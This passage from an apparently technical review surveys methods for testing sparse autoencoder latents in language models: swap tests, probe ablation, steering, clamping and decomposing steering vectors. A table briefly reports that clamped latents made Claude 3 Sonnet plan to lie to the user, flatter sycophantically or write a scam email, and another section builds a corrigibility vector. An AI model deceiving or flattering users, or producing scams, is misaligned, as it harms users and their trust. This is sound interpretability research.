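If we keep the error term, the edited activation is

x′ = x + Σ_{j∈S} (z_j^source − z_j^base) d_j

The fourth step tests whether the latents carry only the country. If the model now answers that people in Paris speak Japanese, the latents carry something broader, perhaps the identity of the city.

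The benchmark gives two success rates. Cause is the share of swaps in which the target attribute takes the source's value. Isolation is the share in which another attribute keeps its original value, averaged over the other attributes. The combined score is

Disentangle = ½ (Cause + Isolation)

For example, if the country changes in 80% of swaps, the language stays the same in 90% and the continent stays the same in 60%, isolation is 75% and the combined score is 77.5%.

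A combined score of 50% can mean complete failure. If the model answers every base prompt correctly and the two cities differ in every attribute, swapping nothing gives a cause score of 0% and an isolation score of 100%. Swapping everything about the city gives the reverse. Both average to 50%, so the combined score is hard to interpret without the two separate scores.

Huang and colleagues tested several methods on Llama2-7B, using cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. On held-out entities, a sparse autoencoder scored 48.6%, compared with 40.5% for replacing the whole activation and 60.1% for the best supervised method. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the autoencoder because a linear classifier chose its latents by how well they predicted the attribute, while the best supervised methods learned directly from the results of swaps.

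The model may not store two attributes separately, so low isolation does not always mean the dictionary is flawed. All five supervised methods in the study had trouble separating a city's country from its language, and its latitude from its longitude. A supervised method therefore gives a useful estimate of how much separation is possible.

### Learning which latents to swap

Trying every possible set of latents is impractical, so researchers often learn a binary mask, which is a list of switches that determines which latents to copy. Each latent i has an adjustable number m_i, and during training its activation is a mixture of the two inputs' values:

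z_i = (1 − σ(m_i/T)) z_i^base + σ(m_i/T) z_i^source

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the m_i to make the model give the desired answers, such as "Japan" for the country and "Europe" for the continent. The researchers gradually lower the temperature T during training, so by the end the mask takes almost all or almost none of each latent's value from the source. For example, if m_i is 0.5, the source's share is 62% at T = 1 and more than 99% at T = 0.1.

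Like any selected group of latents, the mask needs testing on new pairs, ideally ones involving new entities.

A large mask also weakens the claim. Huang and colleagues varied the share of dimensions they swapped from about 1% to about 50%, and larger sets generally raised the cause score but lowered the isolation score. If the mask copies every latent, the answer may change because the swap has replaced nearly all of the model's information about the city at that token. Replacing the whole activation would show the same thing without a dictionary.

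Even a successful mask of moderate size is evidence only about its latents as a group. A latent whose swap affects none of the answers can remain in the mask unless training penalises larger sets. Removing latents one at a time and repeating the swaps would help identify which ones are necessary, although redundant latents could still look unnecessary when removed individually.

### Countries and continents in GPT-2 Small

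Chaudhary and Geiger (2024), in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small*, used learned masks to test four public dictionaries. They looked for one set of latents that would change a city's country but not its continent, and another that would do the opposite. They used 40 cities with single-token names for which GPT-2 Small correctly gave both the country and continent when the prompt included five worked examples. This gave 1,600 pairs for each kind of swap, and they held out 20% for testing. The test pairs came from the same group of cities as the training pairs, which made the task easier.

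They compared the dictionaries with the individual coordinates of the activation, which they call neurons. They also used distributed alignment search (DAS), a supervised method that learns new directions from the results of swaps, to estimate the best achievable score. The table gives the combined score for country swaps, then the score for continent swaps. The last two columns show how much of the model's knowledge of the cities remained when the reconstruction replaced the activation without a swap.

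| Units swapped | Score, layer 1 | Score, layer 5 | Knowledge kept, layer 1 | Knowledge kept, layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 94 / 96 | 94 / 96 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Neurons | 71 / 72 | 73 / 72 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| OpenAI dictionary | 73 / 73 | 70 / 70 | 95 / 95 | 88 / 90 |
| Bloom dictionary | 43 / 45 | 64 / 62 | 56 / 47 | 77 / 86 |
| Apollo dictionary, trained to preserve outputs | 54 / 52 | 44 / 39 | 67 / 35 | 83 / 61 |
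| Apollo dictionary, trained to preserve outputs and later layers | 59 / 57 | 44 / 40 | 1 / 0 | 84 / 76 |

The OpenAI dictionary roughly tied with neurons, and the others did worse. The DAS scores are good evidence that directions separating the two facts exist, so the model's representation does not explain the dictionaries' low scores. Reconstruction damage explains some of them, particularly for the Bloom dictionary at layer 1. The second Apollo dictionary's reconstruction at layer 1 preserved almost no knowledge of the cities, yet country swaps gave the correct country 86% of the time, and these results are hard to reconcile.

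Even the scores of about 70% may reflect very little separation between country and continent. When Chaudhary and Geiger swapped the OpenAI dictionary's country latents at layer 1, the country changed correctly in 95% of cases, but the continent stayed the same in only 51%. When they swapped its continent latents, the country stayed the same in 97% of cases, but the continent changed correctly in only 49%. Crude edits could produce the same pattern. In the first test, copying everything would always change the country correctly, and would preserve the continent whenever both cities were on the same one. In the second, copying nothing would always preserve the country, and the continent would count as correct for those same pairs. If about half the pairs shared a continent, both edits would score about 75%.

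The neuron masks look fairly crude, since they copied 89% of the neurons to change the country and 12% to change the continent. The OpenAI dictionary's country mask copied only 1.5% of the dictionary, but that was around two thirds of the active latents, because only about 2% were active. The share of active latents is therefore a more informative measure of selectivity than the share of the whole dictionary.

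### A supervised dictionary as a yardstick

A supervised method such as DAS shows what a good swap can achieve, but it does not break an activation down into labelled parts as a sparse autoencoder does. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) built a supervised dictionary that does break activations down this way. They studied the indirect-object task from earlier, in which GPT-2 Small has to name the person to whom John gives something. Earlier research had identified the attention heads involved and three attributes they use: the answer name (Mary), the repeated name (John), and which of the two comes first.

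The supervised dictionary has one direction for each value of an attribute, which is the average activation over prompts with that value minus the average over all prompts. The reconstruction is the overall average plus three directions, one for each attribute. Changing the answer name from Mary to Alice means subtracting the "answer is Mary" direction and adding the "answer is Alice" direction.

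The team trained task-specific sparse autoencoders on activations from indirect-object prompts and general ones on activations from ordinary web text, and compared both with this dictionary. In the published version of the paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) added newer autoencoder designs and reached a more favourable conclusion.

#### Are the reconstructions sufficient and necessary?

To test sufficiency, the researchers replaced the activations with their reconstructions and measured how much of the logit difference between the two names remained. It was about 3.3 in the unmodified model. To test necessity, they removed what the dictionary had reconstructed, leaving only the average activation and the error term. If the error term contains nothing useful for the task, this should do as much damage as leaving only the average. The necessity score is

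1 − |L_error − L_mean| / |L_original − L_mean|

where L is the average logit difference under each condition. For example, if the original is 3.3, the average alone gives 0.3, and the average plus the error term gives 0.9, the score is 1 − 0.6/3.0 = 0.8. The remaining 0.2 reflects useful information that the dictionary missed.

The supervised dictionary did well on both measures. Task-specific autoencoders were worse but reasonably good, and general ones were notably worse than those. This test evaluates the reconstruction as a whole, so a dictionary can pass it without separating the attributes.

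#### Can a few latents edit the output?

The second test uses two prompts that differ in one attribute. An algorithm chooses a few latents to remove from the first prompt's activation and a few to add from the second's, bringing the edited activation as close as possible to the second prompt's. The edit succeeds if the model then predicts the same token as it does when researchers replace the first prompt's entire activation with the second's.

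This test is more lenient than RAVEL's in that the algorithm can choose different latents for each pair of prompts, whereas a RAVEL mask has to work for all the cities. It therefore accommodates dictionaries that split an attribute across several latents, each active in different contexts.

An edit that swaps only a few latents can still be imprecise. A dictionary might have a separate latent for every combination of the two names and their order. Swapping one such latent would change the prediction, but it would also replace everything the dictionary represents about the prompt. The researchers therefore measured how much the removed latents had contributed to the reconstruction.

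In the 2024 experiments, edits with the supervised dictionary made the model output the expected token more than 80% of the time, except for some edits to the repeated name, where the model often output the expected token without any edit. Edits with standard task-specific autoencoders could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the answer name, but they required changing more latents. With general autoencoders, a clear effect often required changing 32 or more latents, and the edits sometimes replaced nearly the whole reconstruction. General autoencoders did about as well as task-specific ones whose decoder directions were frozen at random initial values.

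In the 2025 version, two newer designs, gated and TopK autoencoders, were competitive with the supervised dictionary when the edit changed only two latents. Gated autoencoders compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. The TopK autoencoders, like the supervised dictionary, used three active latents per activation.

That success depended on training the autoencoders on the task itself. Task-specific training also worked on a second task, in which the model must continue a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1705 to the year 17" with a later year. Exchanging as few as two latents gave the expected prediction 90% of the time, compared with 38% without an edit. But when the researchers tested general TopK dictionaries on a small model trained on children's stories, changing two to eight latents did not reproduce the full effect of the supervised edit. It therefore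 remains doubtful whether general dictionaries, the kind researchers usually use, allow equally precise edits.

#### Do the interpretations match the causal roles?

For the third test, the researchers labelled latents with properties of the prompt, such as "the answer is Mary". They gave each label an F1 score, which is high only if the latent is active on most prompts with the property and on few others. Many latents had clear labels by this measure, including some in the general dictionaries.

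They then used the labels to choose interventions. In the task-specific dictionaries, keeping only the latents with an F1 score of at least 0.6 often preserved much of the model's performance, and removing them often destroyed much of it. Edits to latents chosen by label also worked almost as well as edits where the algorithm could choose any latents. With general dictionaries, label-based edits again had to change many latents to have a noticeable effect. A general dictionary can therefore contain latents with accurate labels for the names in a sentence, even though swapping a few of them has little effect on the answer.

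The team found two problems in task-specific dictionaries that may explain why swaps can fail. One is what they call occlusion. At one attention head, both names affected the output by similar amounts, but the dictionaries mostly learned latents for the answer name. In the best settings the team tried, about 85% of answer names had a latent with an F1 score of at least 0.5, compared with about 10% of repeated names. The supervised directions for answer names were slightly longer. When the team shrank the answer-name part of the activations and retrained the autoencoders, more latents for repeated names appeared.

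The other problem is over-splitting. The order of the names has only two values, but dictionaries often divided it among ten or more latents, most of which had no clear meaning. In either case, swapping one or two latents can fail even though the model relies heavily on the attribute.

### Using probes instead of the model's output

Swap tests require many runs of the language model. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) proposed a test that needs less compute, called targeted probe perturbation, in *SAEBench*, a suite of eight tests for comparing dictionaries. It uses a set of related classes, such as professions mentioned in short biographies. For each class, the researchers train a probe, a simple classifier that detects the class from the model's activations. They find the latents most relevant to that probe, set them to zero, and measure the accuracy of all the probes again.

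The score is how much more the ablation lowers the intended probe's accuracy than the other probes' accuracy. If ablating the "nurse" latents lowers the nurse probe's accuracy by 25 percentage points and every other probe's by 3, the score is 22 points. A high score means that a small group of latents carries most of the information the probe uses for one class and little about the other classes.

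The test is fast because it uses stored activations and never runs the model's later layers. For the same reason, it cannot show that the model uses a latent. In the French example from the first section, a probe could give equal weight to the coordinate that the model uses and the one that the model does not use. Ablating latent A, which has no effect in the model, would then hurt the probe's performance as much as ablating latent B, which controls the answer.

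The test also has problems as a measure of dictionary quality. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran it with five different random seeds on the same Gemma Scope dictionary of about 65,000 latents for Gemma-2-2B. With 50 latents ablated, the average score was 0.094 with a standard deviation of 0.021. Two dictionaries tested once each would need to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable, which is nearly as large as the score itself. With 50 or more latents ablated, scores also fell during training for every dictionary whose training Chanin tracked, which, taken at face value, would mean that training makes dictionaries worse.

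Chanin also used artificial activations from *SynthSAEBench*, which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) built from features they chose, so the correct dictionary is known. Chanin trained 35 dictionaries with room for about a quarter of the 16,384 features. With ten latents ablated, the test's scores correlated at −0.03 with how closely the dictionaries matched the true features. The correlation was +0.42 for classes based on features the dictionaries had no room to learn, where there should have been none. Chanin recommends against using this test or a related SAEBench test, spurious correlation removal.

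### Current scores on RAVEL

RAVEL did better in the same audit but still has weaknesses. SAEBench's version tests three attributes of cities and three of Nobel laureates. It trains the mask on 7,000 swaps, half of which should change the answer and half of which should not, and tests it on another 3,000. The swaps omit the error term because including it often lowered the combined score by about 0.02. One likely reason is that this term still contains information about the original city. The score therefore applies to swaps in the reconstruction, not in the original activation.

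The Gemma Scope dictionary averaged a combined score of 0.706 across Chanin's five runs. Its average cause score was 0.676, which implies an isolation score of about 0.74. Karvonen and colleagues reported 0.87 for a supervised method on their version of the test, so there is probably still a substantial gap between the dictionary and supervised methods, although the two figures come from separate papers.

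The combined score had a standard deviation of only 0.001 between runs, but cause had a standard deviation of 0.019. Isolation must therefore have fallen by almost as much as cause rose, and vice versa, so the runs produced masks with different trade-offs between changing the target and preserving everything else. A single run can give a fairly precise combined score for a dictionary, but it is less reliable for deciding how completely a particular set of latents controls an attribute.

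Karvonen and colleagues found that dictionaries with more than 400 active latents per token, well above the usual range of 20 to 200, tended to do best on RAVEL. They suggest that sparser dictionaries have to combine several concepts in each latent. Alternatively, having more active latents may give the mask more ways to produce a successful edit. Reporting how many active latents each mask swaps would help distinguish these explanations.

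RAVEL was also one of the few tests in Chanin's audit that could detect small differences between similar dictionaries. But Chanin could not check its scores against the artificial data, because RAVEL needs a real language model whose answers can change.

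## Steering with a latent, and what that proves

Swapping gives a latent a value that it takes on some real input. Steering has no such limit. The researcher picks a number c and adds that multiple of the latent's decoder direction d_j to the activation, usually at every token position while the model generates text:

x′ = x + c · d_j

Steering needs no second prompt or list of correct answers, and its effect is often obvious from the output. But the effect is easy to over-interpret, because the model may never produce an activation like x′ on its own.

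### Adding and clamping

Clamping a latent to c adds (c − z_j) d_j, so the edit depends on the latent's current activation z_j, unlike in steering. Suppose the activation is 4 on one token and 0 on the next. Steering with c = 10 adds 10 d_j at both tokens, while clamping to 10 adds 6 d_j at the first and 10 d_j at the second. Clamping to 2 subtracts 2 d_j at the first token, so clamping to a small positive value can reduce a latent where it is most active.

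The two edits are identical wherever the latent is off and similar at high strengths. Clamping this latent at 100, for example, adds between 90 and 100 at every position. Many papers call both operations "feature steering", so the formula is worth checking. *Scaling Monosemanticity* clamps latents and keeps the error term. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) adds to the latent's activation but passes only the reconstruction to later layers, so by that formula the output also reflects the loss of the error term.

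### Choosing the strength

*Scaling Monosemanticity* expresses steering strength as a multiple of the latent's highest activation on the dictionary's training data. The researchers typically tried multiples between −10 and 10, and usually had to go outside the latent's observed range to get interesting results. They suspect this is because a concept normally activates several related latents at once, while the edit changes only one.

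Giving the steering coefficient c as a multiple of the latent's maximum doesn't show how large the edit is compared with the activation. If d_j has length 1, the edit has length |c|. Suppose the activation has length 200 and two latents have maxima of 10 and 60. Steering at five times the maximum gives edits of length 50 and 300, which are 0.25 and 1.5 times the length of the activation.

The relative length matters because later blocks normalise the activation before using it, so they respond mainly to its direction. If d_j is at right angles to x, the cosine similarity between the edited and original activations is

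1 / √(1 + (c/‖x‖)²)

In the example, this is 0.97 for c = 50, 0.55 for c = 300 and 0.10 for c = 2,000. At the highest strength, later blocks receive almost the same vector at every position and very little information about the prompt.

This is probably one reason the model becomes less fluent as c grows. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, clamping at around 100 times the maximum typically made the model produce nonsense, such as one token repeated indefinitely. Arad and colleagues steered a latent for "hair" while a Gemma 2 model continued the text "She saw a". A low strength had no effect, a well-chosen one produced a sentence about a girl with messy hair, and a high one produced only the word "hair", repeated. The useful range differs between latents, so a steering experiment should test several strengths and report fluency at each.

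### What success shows

If steering makes the model write about the latent's concept, the decoder direction can push the output toward that concept, at that strength and in that context. This is evidence of sufficiency, but it does not show that the model uses the direction this way on ordinary inputs.

The French example from the first section illustrates the difference. Latent A writes to x₁, which had no effect on the output, and the logit for "oui" was 4x₂. Suppose the model also adds max(0, x₁ − 5) to that logit. On real text x₁ is never above 1, so the extra term is always zero and ablating A still changes nothing. Steering A with c = 10 on an English sentence raises x₁ from 0 to 10 and the logit by 5. The model now outputs "oui" more often, as the label "French" would lead us to expect, but only because of a term that has no effect on real text.

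Because steering doesn't use the encoder, any other method that found the same direction would give the same result.

When a latent's label is based only on the text that activates it, successful steering suggests that later layers also respond to the decoder direction much as the label implies. The evidence is stronger if the effect appears at strengths the latent reaches on real text, and stronger still if ablating the latent weakens the same behaviour where it occurs naturally.

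### Why failure is ambiguous

A steering experiment can fail because the strength was too low to have an effect or so high that it damaged the model. It may also fail because the effect requires another latent to be active. In the earlier example, where the output is the product of two latents, raising one does nothing while the other is zero, although both are necessary for a nonzero output.

The experiment may also measure the wrong effect. Arad and colleagues describe a latent that is active on the word "primary". Steering it did not make the model write "primary". At high strength, the model mostly wrote "school", as if "primary" had been the previous word. By a count of the word "primary", this would be a near-total failure, yet the output is good evidence that later layers read the direction. A latent that helps the model copy or follow rules could fail in a similar way, because it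 has no topic of its own to add.

### Clamped latents in Claude 3 Sonnet

The best-known demonstration is the Golden Gate Bridge latent in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. When the researchers clamped it to ten times its maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to identify itself as the bridge. Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude* describes the more general effect, which was that the model's replies began to focus on the bridge. The paper reports many other clamps, including these:

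| Latent | Clamp, as a multiple of the maximum | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Transit infrastructure | 5 | Mentions a bridge where it otherwise would not |
| Sycophantic praise | 5 | Praises the user extravagantly for "inventing" a well-known saying |
| Secrecy | 5 | Plans, in its written reasoning, to lie to the user |
| Internal conflict | 2 | Admits that it cannot forget a word on request |
| Scam emails | 10 | Writes a scam email that it would normally refuse to write |
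| AI assistant | −2 | Describes itself as a person |

*Scaling Monosemanticity* calls the steering results "compelling evidence" that its labels match how the model uses the latents, which is too strong for most of these cases. The clamps put latents well outside their normal range, often in contexts where they would be inactive, and the examples are single prompts that the researchers chose to show. For instance, a negative clamp on the code-error latent made the model rewrite faulty code correctly, but the researchers acknowledge that this effect depended on the details of the prompt.

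The evidence for a latent labelled "addition" is stronger. It is active on the names of functions that add numbers, including those that do so by calling another function. The researchers clamped the latent to five times its maximum and asked the model for the output of a function that multiplied 1 by 2. The model answered 3 and said that the function returned a sum. The latent also had one of the ten strongest attributions when the model evaluated code that did involve addition. Unlike the clamping result, this attribution is evidence that the latent affects the output in normal use.

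The researchers also tested whether a simpler vector would work as well. They took seven cases in which clamping a latent had succeeded and, for each, subtracted the average activation on negative examples from the average on positive examples, using only one or two examples. After manual tuning of the strength, the resulting vector worked about as well as the latent in two cases and failed to steer usefully in five. This comparison favours latents, because the researchers chose cases where latents had succeeded and used very few examples to build the alternative. They note that with more examples the other methods might do as well or better.

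### Social-bias latents and their side effects

Five months later, Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured the effects of steering instead of relying on individual examples. The researchers steered 29 latents related to social bias and political ideology in the same model, using factors from −20 to 20. They tested general ability with multiple-choice knowledge tests, and bias with BBQ, a set of questions designed to detect reliance on stereotypes.

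For all 29 latents, steering factors between −5 and 5 had relatively little effect on general ability, and accuracy fell sharply beyond that range. The shared range is surprising, although these latents cover only a few related topics and the dictionary contains millions of latents.

Within this range, many latents had effects that matched their labels. Raising the factor for an anti-abortion latent from −5 to 5 increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and doing the same for a left-wing latent decreased it by 47%. Both figures appear to be percentage points. Raising the factor for a latent labelled "multiple perspectives and balance" from 0 to 5 reduced the age-bias score by 17% and the disability-bias score by 7%.

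Other effects did not match the topics the latents are active on. A latent for "gender bias awareness", which is active on discussions of gender bias, increased the gender-bias score by 10% and the age-bias score by 13%, although it is not necessarily active on text about age. The anti-abortion latent increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while a latent about immigration increased it by only 3.9%.

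These off-target effects may occur because the anti-abortion latent writes something broader than its label, such as a conservative point of view. Pushing the activation far enough in many other directions might also change answers to questions of this kind. Steering unrelated latents by the same amount would help to test this. Some of the smaller differences could be noise, because the researchers estimated each answer's probability from only ten samples. They also steered the model both while it processed the question and while it generated the answer, so the edit may have changed how the model interpreted the question.

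Anthropic concluded that the text that activates a latent doesn't reliably predict what steering with it will do. This view is more cautious than the one in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. It is also better supported, because it comes from measured effects on several outcomes, including ones that the latent's label did not predict.

### AxBench: latents against prompts and simple vectors

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) systematically compared latents with other ways of controlling a model, which neither of these studies did. It used instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers each. For each layer, it sampled 500 concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope latents on Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues latents. The task was to make the model include the concept in its answer to an unrelated instruction.

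Another language model gave each answer three grades of 0, 1 or 2, for presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, which penalises a low grade heavily. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and any grade of 0 gives 0. For each concept and steering method, the team tried 14 strengths on ten instructions, chose the best strength using five of the instructions, and reported the score on the other five.

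The simplest alternative vector is a difference in means, the average activation on text with the concept minus the average on text without it. The team computed it from 144 short examples per concept, written by another language model or by the steered model. The table also includes LoRA, which fine-tunes the model by training small additions to its weights, and ReFT-r1, the team's own method, which learns one direction for both detecting and steering a concept. The win rate is the share of concepts on which a method beat the latent that originally had the label, counting ties as half.

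| Method | Average score (0 to 2) | Win rate against the labelled latent |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 94.5% |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 82.5% |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 81.8% |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 58.7% |
| Latent with the original label | 0.165 | – |
| Latent chosen using the 144 examples | 0.157 | 48.8% |
| Linear probe direction | 0.098 | 43.0% |

Prompting scored far higher than the latents, but difference in means scored only somewhat higher. Its advantage came mostly from the earlier layer in each model, and at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B it scored 0.158 to the latents' 0.140. The latents also scored higher than several other vectors, including linear probes, even though the probes used labelled data. Almost all the vectors scored low, which suggests that much of the problem is steering with a single direction, whatever its source.

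For every steering method, relevance to the instruction fell steadily as the strength rose. Better detection did not always mean better steering. Latents chosen using the labelled examples were much better at detecting the concept than latents with the original labels (0.917 against 0.695, where 0.5 is chance), but slightly worse for steering.

Wu and colleagues added the decoder direction in their main experiment. When they clamped the latents instead, the average score fell to 0.088. This is surprising because the two edits are identical wherever the latent is off. They also found that very weak clamps had much the same effect as very strong ones. Their published formula may explain these results, because it subtracts the encoder's raw output, without its bias or threshold, instead of the latent's actual activation. If their code did the same, it would often have made a large edit where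 the latent was off, even at low strength. The clamping score is therefore weak evidence against clamping in general.

They also warn that the latents' poor results are partly due to their labels, since Neuronpedia's automatic labels tend to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

### The reply: better latents and better labels

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underestimated latents. They used the same grading scheme on Gemma-2-9B but changed several other things:

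- **Labels.** They matched latents to the tags that users give to posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums, such as "baseball". A latent matched a tag well if it was active on a large enough share of the tokens in most posts with the tag and in few others.
- **Selection.** They kept only tags with at least 50 posts, removed latents that did little to promote their associated tokens in a quick test, and kept the 50 best matches per forum.
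- **Strength.** They clamped latents at 20 values from 100 to 575, and chose the best value for each latent using 20 instructions instead of ten.
- **Dictionaries.** They used layers 17 and 32 instead of 20 and 31, and dictionaries with only about ten active latents per token.

With these changes, latents for several of the forums scored about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, roughly 0.6 for this model. Prompting still scored higher. The researchers had tuned their method only on layer 32 and seven of the forums, so the results at layer 17 are a fair test of whether it generalises.

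They also tested which changes mattered. Removing the test of the latents' effect on tokens lowered scores only modestly, and less sparse dictionaries did about as well. The selected latents beat random ones even when both kept their original Neuronpedia labels, so the improvement doesn't come only from clearer labels. Tuning the strength for each latent is less likely to explain the gap than the paper suggests. The paper describes AxBench as using one strength for all latents, but Wu and colleagues report choosing the strength separately for each concept.

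The evidence for the claim in the paper's title, that latents can outperform simple baselines, has a serious weakness. Jørgensen and Hansen reran prompting on their new labels, but took the scores for LoRA and the difference in means from AxBench, which used different concepts. Prompting scored higher on the new labels, so the concepts were probably easier to express, and the other baselines might have scored higher too. The comparison between latents and prompting is better evidence because both methods used the same labels, and latents scored nearly as high as prompting when graded only on whether the concept was present.

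### Whether the results conflict

Most of the apparent conflict comes from testing different groups of latents. When Jørgensen and Hansen steered 100 random latents using their Neuronpedia labels, the scores were largely consistent with AxBench's. Their method kept at most 550 matches per layer, or 0.4% of a dictionary of about 131,000 latents. AxBench estimates how well a typical labelled latent steers, and their reply shows that careful selection can find some that steer much better. The examples in *Scaling Monosemanticity* support only the weaker claim that such latents exist.

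Steering scores depend on the experimental set-up as well as on which latents the researchers choose. Arad and colleagues ran AxBench on Gemma-2-9B at the same two layers as the original study. Latents selected for their effect on the output scored 0.546 and 0.470. Even without selection, latents scored 0.293 and 0.387, compared with 0.191 and 0.140 in the original study. At the second layer, layer 31, most of the improvement came from something other than selection, so AxBench's absolute scores are not a fixed property of the dictionaries.

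The studies disagree about whether latents steer better than difference vectors. The five-to-two result in *Scaling Monosemanticity* used one or two examples per vector and cases where latents had already succeeded, so AxBench is better evidence when labelled examples are available. Nobody has settled the question for well-chosen latents. Doing so would require computing difference vectors for the same concepts that Jørgensen and Hansen used.

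These rankings don't measure how often the model uses its latents. Prompting may win because developers train models to follow instructions, and its success is not evidence against a latent's causal role. A latent could also score high on AxBench and have no effect when ablated on ordinary text. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "an exercise in controlled damage" and consider it mainly useful for checking labels rather than for controlling deployed models.

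### Why a dictionary misreads a steering vector

Researchers sometimes already have a vector that steers the model, usually a difference in means, and want to know which latents it consists of. *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (Mayne, Yang and Mahdi, 2024) shows that the obvious method, feeding the vector to the encoder to see which latents become active, gives misleading results.

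They built a vector for corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept correction, from 340 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair had the same question but different answers, one corrigible and one not. The vector is the average difference between their activations at layer 14 of Gemma-2-2B. The researchers fed it to the encoder, then did the same with a vector of zeros:

| Latent | Activation for the corrigibility vector | Activation for the zero vector |
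|---|---|---|
| 4888 | 95.04 | 89.06 |
| 15603 | 36.34 | 35.94 |
| 7589 | 18.89 | 19.80 |
| 2350 | 11.35 | 10.74 |

Four of the five most active latents were the same for both vectors, at nearly the same strengths. A researcher who read the labels of these latents would be interpreting the encoder's biases and learning almost nothing about corrigibility.

This happens because the encoder was trained on whole activations. Each activation consists of an average part μ, present on nearly every input, and a part that varies. For a latent with encoder direction w and bias b, training sets b so that w · μ + b is close to zero. Latent 4888 has a bias of 86.20, which offsets a large negative w · μ. Subtracting one activation from another removes μ, so the encoder adds 86.20 with nothing to offset it.

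Rescaling the steering vector can give it the length of a normal activation, but it still lacks the average component that normal activations have, so it is still unlike anything the encoder was trained on.

The encoder also cannot output negative values. Some latents are more active on the non-corrigible answers, so the difference should contain negative amounts of them. This was true of 51.2% of the latents that were active on either kind of prompt. The encoder outputs zero for these latents, which makes them look irrelevant.

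When a steering vector suppresses one latent, the encoder can report a different latent instead. For the corrigibility vector, it reported latent 3517, which was rarely active on corrigible or non-corrigible prompts. Latent 14004 was active on the non-corrigible prompts, and its direction has a cosine similarity of −0.82 with that of 3517, so moving 10 units away from 14004 also moves about 8 units towards 3517. The more natural interpretation is that the vector suppresses 14004.

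Mayne and colleagues suggest encoding the original activations first and subtracting afterwards. The decoder is linear, so if z̄_j⁺ and z̄_j⁻ are latent j's average activations on the two sets of prompts, the steering vector v is exactly

v = Σ_j (z̄_j⁺ − z̄_j⁻) d_j + (ē⁺ − ē⁻)

where ē⁺ and ē⁻ are the average error terms. The decoder bias cancels, negative amounts are allowed, and the encoder receives only normal activations. The researchers had not yet tested this approach, and they note that using two reconstructions may increase the error.

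Even a correct decomposition would show only what the vector contains, not which parts of it change the model's behaviour. To identify those parts, one could steer with the sum over latents alone and with the error part alone, and then remove the largest latents from the vector one at a time. If most of the effect comes from the error part, the latents' labels do not explain why the vector works.

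## Comparing what a latent reads with what it writes

A latent's label describes what its encoder direction detects, while ablation, patching and steering test the effects of its decoder direction. Both directions are in the dictionary's weights, so researchers can compare them without running the model.

### Why the two directions differ

The encoder has to detect a concept while other concepts are present in the same activation, whereas the decoder has to rebuild the part of the activation that goes with the concept. One vector can do both perfectly only if the latent's decoder direction is orthogonal to those of all other latents.

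In the earlier worked example, two latents had decoder directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8). Suppose only the second concept is present, at strength 1, so the activation is (0.6, 0.8). If the first latent read along its own decoder direction, it would measure 0.6 although its concept is absent. A threshold above 0.6 would keep the latent off in this case. But with the first concept at strength 3 and the second at 1, the first latent would still measure 3.6 instead of 3.

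The encoder direction (1, −0.75) avoids both errors, because its inner product is 0 with (0.6, 0.8) and 1 with (1, 0). Its cosine similarity with the latent's decoder direction is 1/1.25 = 0.8. If two decoder directions have a cosine similarity of ρ, an encoder direction in the same plane that is orthogonal to the other latent's decoder direction has a cosine similarity of √(1 − ρ²) with its own. For ρ = 0.9, that is only 0.44. Real dictionaries have far more latents than the activation has coordinates, so no encoder direction can be orthogonal to all the other decoder directions, and training produces a compromise.

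Measured values fit this account. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports an average cosine of 0.57 between the two directions, with lower values for latents that closely resemble another latent. Liu and Deng found an average of about 0.8 in the Gemma Scope dictionaries for Gemma-2-9B, falling to about 0.55 in early layers. The Llama Scope dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B had much lower values at every depth. Even 0.55 is far from chance, since two random directions in 2,304 dimensions (the size of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream) usually have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. Because the typical value varies so much, a latent's cosine is informative only when compared with those of other latents in the same dictionary.

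Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, prefer the inner product of the encoder and decoder vectors, which they call the alignment score. It measures how much adding the decoder vector to the activation raises the latent's input. In the example above, the score is 1 although the cosine is 0.8, so it does not penalise an encoder for avoiding interference. In dictionaries for three language models, the scores formed two clusters, one near 1 and one near 0.

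Brzozowski and Chung conjecture that latents with scores near or below zero are uninterpretable artefacts of training. In dictionaries for a Pythia model, the score had a correlation of 0.65 with how closely a latent matched one in a second, larger dictionary. Its correlation with automated interpretability scores was 0.32, which would account for only about 10% of the variation. Dictionaries they trained with every score fixed at 1 reconstructed activations better, and almost all of their latents fired at least once. Forcing the encoder and decoder directions to be identical made reconstruction worse, which is good evidence that the two need some freedom to differ.

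### What a high or low cosine implies

None of these results measures whether the model uses a latent, and the cosine cannot settle that question. In the French example from the first section, the coordinates x₁ and x₂ were always equal, and the logit for "oui" was 4x₂. Latents A and B each read and wrote the same coordinate. Now add a second dictionary with latents C and D, which read one coordinate and write the other:

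| Latent | Reads | Writes | Cosine | Effect of ablation on the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₁ | x₁ | 1 | 0 |
| B | x₂ | x₂ | 1 | −4 |
| C | x₂ | x₁ | 0 | 0 |
| D | x₁ | x₂ | 0 | −4 |

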